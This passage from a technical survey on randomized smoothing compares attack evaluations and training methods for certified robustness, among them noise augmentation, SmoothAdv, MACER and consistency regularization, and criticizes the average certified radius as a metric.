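| Disp | VTFeed | 94.1% | 0% | 74.5% |
| Slack | Sleipnir2 | 57.9% | 2.9% | 85.3% |
| Slack | VTFeed | 96.0% | 1.0% | 43.9% |

The direct attacks show that smoothing offers moderate protection in three cases and makes the detector easier to fool in the fourth. A tester who ran only the transferred attacks would conclude instead that smoothing stops nearly all of these attacks. Neither result contradicts the certificates, because these attacks typically change tens of thousands of bytes.

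Transferred attacks can be stronger than direct ones, however. GAMMA, a gradient-free attack that appends parts of harmless files, succeeded on 99.6% of Sleipnir2 files when transferred but on only 54.1% when aimed directly at the smoothed detector. The direct search evidently missed many adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and counting the best result for each input, which would allow for both transferred and direct attacks.

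### Transferred attacks in a recent evaluation

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) still relies on transferred attacks to evaluate a smoothed detector. It runs PGD on a separate model built with XGBoost, a decision-tree method, and tests the resulting adversarial examples on the detector. Decision trees also have piecewise constant outputs, so running PGD on them requires its own approximation.

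The detector's empirical robustness exceeded its certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to a conservative confidence bound, since each certificate used only 200 votes. This plausibly explains part of the gap, because 200 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 1.83σ at α = 0.001. But a weak transferred attack would produce the same pattern, and the tests can't separate the two effects.

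The two figures also measure different things. The empirical figure leaves out inputs that the detector misclassified before the attack, while certified accuracy normally counts them as failures. The attack could also change every feature by the stated amount, while the certificate only covers changes whose total ℓ2 norm is within that amount. The paper therefore presents the comparison as a consistency check rather than a proof.

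## Training a classifier that will be certified by hard votes

Training a network through its soft scores and then certifying its hard votes gives valid certificates. But the radii may be smaller than they could be, because training can lower a soft loss by raising the network's confidence without changing any hard votes.

Suppose there are two classes. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on 90% of the noise samples and 0.01 on the rest. Network B gives it 0.55 on all of them.

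| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cross-entropy, E[−log F_c] | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Soft smoothed loss, −log E[F_c] | 0.210 | 0.598 |
| Hard smoothed loss, −log P(vote for c) | 0.105 | 0 |
| Hard certified radius | 1.28σ | limited only by the number of votes |

Both soft losses are lower for network A, but network B has the larger certified radius under hard votes. This conflict matters when a network lacks the capacity to classify every noisy input both correctly and confidently, and disappears when it can.

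### Noise augmentation

The simplest training method adds Gaussian noise to the training images. Cohen and colleagues adopted it from Lecuyer and colleagues. They point out that training on clean images is a poor substitute in high dimensions, where almost no noisy copies land close to the original. At σ = 0.5, the ℓ2 distance between a CIFAR-10 image and a noisy copy is typically about 28.

Each training step works as follows:

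1. Add a fresh noise vector to each image in the batch, with the same σ that certification will use.
2. Run the soft base classifier F on the noisy images and compute the cross-entropy, −log F_c, where c is the correct class.
3. Backpropagate through the softmax and update the weights.

Cohen and colleagues justify this loss in an appendix. Ideally, training would maximize log P(f(x + ε) = c), the logarithm of the hard smoothed probability. They replace the 0/1 vote with the softmax output, which gives log E[F_c(x + ε)]. Jensen's inequality says that, for a concave function such as the logarithm, the function of an average is at least the average of the function:

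log E[F_c(x + ε)] ≥ E[log F_c(x + ε)]

Reversing the signs gives

−log E[F_c(x + ε)] ≤ E[−log F_c(x + ε)]

The right-hand side is the loss that noise augmentation minimizes, so this loss is an upper bound on the soft smoothed loss. For network A, the soft smoothed loss is 0.210 and the bound is 0.555. The two are equal only if F_c has the same value for every noise sample, as in network B. Lowering an upper bound doesn't always lower the quantity it bounds, so the argument makes noise augmentation plausible but doesn't prove that it finds the best soft-smoothed classifier.

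The average cross-entropy also bounds the hard votes directly, which the appendix does not mention. A noisy copy that votes for a wrong class gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so it adds at least log 2 = 0.693 to the loss. If h is the hard smoothed probability of the correct class, then

1 − h ≤ E[−log F_c(x + ε)] / 0.693

An average loss of 0.1 guarantees that h is at least 0.856, so the radius is at least 1.06σ. Guaranteeing a radius of 2σ requires an average loss below 0.016. The bound is loose for network A, where it guarantees only h ≥ 0.20 although h is 0.9. Still, a low enough loss on noisy images always produces a good hard-smoothed classifier.

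Cohen and colleagues also varied the training noise while certifying at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy fell when the two noise levels differed, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

### When training noise helps and when it hurts

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, ask whether noise augmentation always helps. They assume two classes and a learner that finds the best possible classifier for its training data, with or without noise, and compare the error rates after smoothing. The answer depends on the "interference distance", roughly the average distance between separate regions of the same class.

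If the regions are far apart, training noise only does harm. In a one-dimensional example, the inputs are spread evenly and class 1 occupies the interval from −1 to 1. Smoothing the ideal classifier with σ = 1 shrinks this interval to about ±0.93, because noisy copies of inputs near its ends often land outside. A classifier trained with the same noise learns the shrunken interval, and smoothing shrinks it again, to about ±0.84.

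Training noise can help if the regions are close together. Suppose class 1 consists of very narrow stripes that fill two thirds of the space to the right of an edge, with only class 0 to the left. If a classifier has learned every stripe and is then smoothed with σ = 0.5, its class 1 region begins 0.34 to the right of the edge, where half of an input's noisy copies land on stripes. Training with a noise level of 0.1 instead merges the stripes into one solid region that begins only 0.07 to the right of the edge, and smoothing doesn't move its flat boundary. Training with a noise level of 0.5 also merges the stripes, but the region begins at 0.34, the same place as without training noise.

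In this example, the best training noise is weaker than the smoothing noise. Pal and Sulam also conclude from their proofs that the two noise levels need not match, and they report better results on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 when the levels are allowed to differ. Their experiments suggest that real image data have small interference distances, which would explain why noise augmentation usually helps.

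The theory covers accuracy on unperturbed inputs, whereas Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy, so the advice on matching noise levels may differ between the two goals. The theory also assumes a learner that finds the ideal classifier. A real network trained on clean images can behave arbitrarily on noisy ones, which is what originally motivated noise augmentation.

### Adversarial training with SmoothAdv

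Noise augmentation trains the network around each original image. Salman and colleagues instead train it around a nearby image that their SmoothAdv attack has chosen to lower the soft smoothed probability of the correct class. For each training image, the method does the following:

1. Draw m noise vectors.
2. Take T attack steps from the original image, using the average soft score over those m noisy copies, and keep the total perturbation within a limit r.
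3. Add the same m noise vectors to the perturbed image.
4. Train the network on the m results with ordinary cross-entropy.

The attack and the weight update therefore use different losses. The attack raises the −log of the average probability, while the update lowers the average of the −log probabilities, which is the upper bound from noise augmentation. The two losses are equal when m = 1.

In a separate comparison, Salman and colleagues used m = 1 and two attack steps, and SmoothAdv still gave higher certified accuracy than training on ordinary adversarial examples of the base classifier, with or without added noise. The order of the logarithm and the average can't explain this, because it makes no difference when m = 1. A more likely reason is that the ordinary attack is computed on the clean image and doesn't account for noise added afterward, while SmoothAdv attacks the same noisy copy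 that the network then trains on.

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images certified at each radius. The last row adds pre-training on small ImageNet pictures and 500,000 unlabeled images.

| Training method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 61 | 43 | 22 | 13 | 4 |
| SmoothAdv | 73 | 58 | 38 | 29 | 16 |
| SmoothAdv with extra data | 81 | 63 | 37 | 29 | 16 |

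Extra data helped at small radii but did little beyond 1.0. On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0, using only one noise vector and one or two attack steps per image.

Each SmoothAdv figure for CIFAR-10 is the best result at that radius from a grid of up to 640 settings, while the noise-augmentation figures come from a few noise levels. Choosing the best of many networks on the test images slightly favors SmoothAdv. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, so we estimate that luck could account for one or two points of the measured gains of 12 to 16 points.

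The trained networks also produce more decisive votes. At radius 1.0, the certification procedure abstained on 29.5% of CIFAR-10 images with the best noise-augmented network and on 5.8% with the best SmoothAdv network. A larger attack limit r raised certified accuracy at large radii and lowered it at small ones, and accuracy on unperturbed images sometimes fell slightly.

The main drawback is computing time. With 8 noise vectors and 10 attack steps, each image needs 80 forward and backward passes to find the perturbation and 8 more to train on it.

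### MACER: training on the certified radius itself

Zhai and colleagues avoid attacks altogether by putting the certified radius into the loss. Their method, MACER, starts from the certified error at a chosen radius R₀, which is 1 for an image that the classifier fails to certify at R₀ and 0 otherwise. An image can fail because the smoothed label is wrong, or because the label is right but the radius is below R₀. MACER uses one loss for each kind of failure, and the losses should satisfy three conditions:

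- **Upper bound.** Each loss is at least as large as the 0/1 error it replaces.
- **Differentiability.** Each loss has a usable gradient with respect to the weights.
- **Numerical stability.** A computer can evaluate the losses and their gradients without overflow.

For wrong labels, MACER uses −log p̂_c, where p̂_c is the average soft score of the correct class over k noisy copies. Unlike noise augmentation, it takes the logarithm after averaging. Zhai and colleagues state that this loss is at least 1 whenever the label is wrong, but that is not quite true, since the loss is 0.80 if the correct class loses with an average score of 0.45. Dividing the loss by log 2 would make the bound hold.

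For small radii, MACER replaces the hard certified radius with the soft one, which meets the second condition:

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p̂_c) − Φ⁻¹(p̂_b))

where b is the strongest competing class. It then applies a hinge, a loss that falls in a straight line and stays at zero beyond a threshold:

(λσ/2) · max(γ − (Φ⁻¹(p̂_c) − Φ⁻¹(p̂_b)), 0)

The weight λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. MACER applies the robustness loss only to images whose soft label is already correct. In the main experiments γ is 8, so the loss reaches zero at a soft radius of 4σ. This cutoff is sensible because even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 3.8σ.

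The hinge is there for numerical stability. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which is 2.5 at p = 0.5, 38 at 0.99 and about 2,500 at 0.9999. Zhai and colleagues say that maximizing the radius directly would therefore produce exploding gradients, and they prove that the hinge keeps the derivative bounded. For two classes and γ = 8, we calculate a bound of about 7,500, which is still large.

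The softmax offsets most of this growth. With two classes, ∇p̂_c is a weighted sum of the noisy copies' margin gradients, and the weights add up to at most β(1 − p̂_c), where β is the inverse temperature. Multiplying the weights by the derivative of Φ⁻¹ makes their sum at most 1.25β for any p̂_c above one half, so the weight gradient need not explode in exact arithmetic. In single precision, however, p̂_c rounds to 1 when it is within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1, and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite.

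MACER sets β to 16, so that a small score lead counts almost as a full vote. With two classes, a lead of 0.2 gives a soft score of 0.96, compared with 0.55 at β = 1. MACER applies this large β only to the radius loss to keep training stable.

Their experiments with different values of β give a rough idea of how much soft training loses. They measured the average certified radius, which is the hard certified radius averaged over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, this average rose from 0.513 at β = 1 to 0.556 at β = 16, then fell to 0.517 at β = 64. At σ = 0.5, the best β was 2, and results changed little up to β = 32 before dropping sharply at β = 64. These results fit the trade-off described earlier between closeness to the hard votes and noise in the gradient.

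Two mismatches with certification remain even at a large β. The upper bound applies to the certified error of the soft-smoothed classifier, not the hard one. MACER also trains on the full radius formula, which uses the runner-up's probability, while certification uses the short formula. Spreading wrong votes over several classes could then raise a network's training radius without raising its certified radius.

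### Radii and training times

Zhai and colleagues compared the three methods at σ = 0.25. The times are for one P100 graphics processor on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. This hardware is now old, so only the ratios between the times still matter.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, average radius | CIFAR-10, hours | ImageNet, average radius | ImageNet, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 0.416 | 1.3 | 0.470 | 53.9 |
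| SmoothAdv | 0.538 | 82.9 | 0.528 | 193.1 |
| MACER | 0.556 | 61.6 | 0.544 | 117.9 |

MACER took less time to train than SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10, even though it made 440 passes through the training data and SmoothAdv made 150. When MACER also made 150 passes, it trained in 21 hours, about a quarter of SmoothAdv's time, and reached an average certified radius of 0.531, slightly below SmoothAdv's.

Part of the gain over noise augmentation comes from changes other than the radius loss, such as the extra noisy copies and longer training. When Zhai and colleagues removed that loss by setting λ to zero but kept the 16 noisy copies per image, the average radius was 0.488, compared with 0.416 for noise augmentation and 0.556 for the full method. The other changes therefore accounted for about half of the improvement. At σ = 0.5, where the total improvement was larger, they accounted for only about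 a tenth of it.

The average also doesn't show how MACER and SmoothAdv differ by radius. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, MACER certified 59% of images at radius 0.5 and SmoothAdv certified 57%, but at radius 0.75 MACER certified 43% and SmoothAdv certified 47%. SmoothAdv is therefore the better choice for protection at radius 0.75, although its average is lower.

### Why the average certified radius can mislead

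Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using this average. They surveyed 13 papers from leading conferences and found that seven claimed the best results so far based on the average alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

Their theorem concerns a classifier that always returns the same class. All its votes agree, so its certified radius on images of that class grows without limit as the number of votes increases, and so does its average radius. For a balanced two-class dataset at σ = 1, they compare it with a classifier that gets 90% of the noisy copies of every image right:

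| Votes per image | Always the same class | 90% right on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of votes grows. Beyond 200 votes, the constant classifier always ranks first, although it is wrong on half the images.

With ten classes, this failure is harmless at realistic sample sizes. On CIFAR-10 with 100,000 votes per image, the constant classifier would have an average radius of 0.38σ, or about 0.095 at σ = 0.25. We calculate that matching MACER's average radius of 0.556 would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ votes per image.

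A more practical problem is that Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising the hard smoothed probability of one image from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens its radius from 2.33σ to 3.09σ. That adds as much to the average as correcting the label of a misclassified image and raising its radius from 0 to 0.76σ. An image with a probability below one half adds nothing, so small increases in its probability that leave it below one half don't raise the average.

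Training can't use this average directly, so Sun and colleagues tested whether the substitute losses share its bias. On CIFAR-10, the newer methods left more images with probabilities near 0 or 1 than noise augmentation did. The researchers also measured how strongly images influence the weights by the length of the loss gradient. For noise augmentation, the average length for easy images (those with a probability above one half) was 0.45 times that for hard images. The ratio was 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for CAT-RS, a later method with a higher average radius.

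MACER's radius loss has the same bias because it is a soft, capped version of the average certified radius and skips images that the soft smoothed classifier misclassifies. Its cross-entropy loss still includes those images.

To show how far the bias alone could go, Sun and colleagues modified noise augmentation in three ways:

- After a warm-up period, they discarded training images with low smoothed probabilities.
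- They sampled images with larger certified radii more often.
- They replaced a random noise vector with another of the same length that made the network misclassify the image, if an attack could find one.

This method gave the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels tested. On ImageNet, it achieved between 85% and 97% of the best earlier method's improvement over noise augmentation.

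Their tests also change how MACER compares with SmoothAdv. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, with certified accuracy in percent. Noise augmentation used four noisy copies per image here, and consistency regularization is described later.

| Training method | Average radius | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 0.486 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 |
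| MACER | 0.529 | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 40.8 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.544 | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 |
| Consistency regularization | 0.547 | 75.8 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 46.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.564 | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 |

SmoothAdv now has a larger average radius than MACER, as it does at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. MACER's original lead of 0.018 at σ = 0.25 is therefore too small to show that it produces more robust networks. MACER's shorter training time compared with SmoothAdv does not depend on the metric. The criticism also does not affect the gains that Salman and colleagues reported for SmoothAdv over noise augmentation, because those gains are in certified accuracy at fixed radii.

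The evidence does not show that all the progress was an artifact, and Sun and colleagues themselves conclude that the field has made real progress at large radii. At σ = 0.25, discarding hard images, with no other change, left accuracy at radius 0 almost the same (81.2%) and raised it at every other radius in the table. At σ = 1, it lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 51.5% to 46.8%.

They recommend reporting, for each radius, the best certified accuracy across all noise levels. If the number of votes may vary, they suggest publishing the distribution of hard smoothed probabilities, estimated from a large sample. One network is clearly better than another if, for every threshold between 1/2 and 1, more of its images have a hard smoothed probability above the threshold.

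### Rewarding agreement between noisy copies

*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* criticizes both SmoothAdv and MACER for substituting the soft average for the hard vote. Minimizing a cross-entropy based on the soft average pushes the network toward probabilities near 1, which a large hard radius does not require, as network B shows. This rules out many networks that would have certified equally well.

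The paper starts from a condition on the votes themselves. If F returns the same probabilities for every noisy copy of an image, all the copies vote the same way and the hard smoothed probability of the winning class is 1. The training loss therefore adds a penalty for disagreement to noise augmentation:

E[−log F_c(x + ε)] + λ · E[cross-entropy between F(x + ε) and F̂(x)]

Here F̂(x) is the average of F over the noisy copies. Training differentiates the soft scores of individual copies and their average, but not a certified radius. Certification still uses 100,000 hard votes.

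The paper's own objection still partly applies to its penalty. If every copy gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the copies agree perfectly, but the cross-entropy is 0.673 and falls only if the network becomes more confident. The paper also tested penalties based on squared differences and on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, both of which are zero when the copies agree. These also improved certified robustness, though the cross-entropy version worked particularly well. In every version, the noise-augmentation part of the loss rewards confidence. In an example from handwritten digits, however, the trained network had lower and more consistent confidence than the alternatives, so the pressure toward certainty was at least weaker in practice.

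The method needs only two noisy copies per image and no attack. The paper reports that one of its CIFAR-10 networks was more robust than those from the other methods it tested and trained 2.7 times as fast. Combining the penalty with SmoothAdv raised the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.785 to 0.799, a small gain on a doubtful metric. The table above gives firmer evidence for consistency regularization, which beats SmoothAdv at every radius except 0.75.

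### Denoisers and adjustable noise

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and removes the noise before classification. According to Sun and colleagues, a 2020 paper by Salman and others showed that adding a denoiser can give strong certificates to a classifier not trained for robustness. Later methods use diffusion models, which suit this task because they generate images by removing noise step by step.

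The theorem applies to the denoiser and the classifier together as a single base classifier, so hard votes work as before and certification needs no gradient. Training the combination still requires backpropagating through soft scores, and through the denoiser if its weights are also being trained.

Hard-vote classifiers that use a denoiser can do better than those trained with the methods above. At radius 1, the best certified accuracy in the ImageNet comparison by Sun and colleagues is 44.0%, while the hard-vote baseline of Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, which used a denoiser, reached 51.6%. But the networks differ in size and training, so the gap does not measure the effect of denoising alone.

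All these methods fix one noise level σ for every image, which forces a choice between accuracy at small radii and certificates at large ones. Sun and colleagues suggest varying σ, but they warn that early attempts usually broke the guarantee. The proof assumes that the original and perturbed images receive the same noise. If a program picks σ separately for each image, a perturbation might change σ. The same problem arises when a program picks the output function for each image.

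The guarantee holds again if the choice of σ is also certified. For example, one smoothed classifier could pick σ from a short list, and another could use that σ to label the image. The label is then guaranteed not to change within the smaller of the two certified radii. Picking σ from a list is another hard decision, so training the first classifier by backpropagation would also require soft scores.
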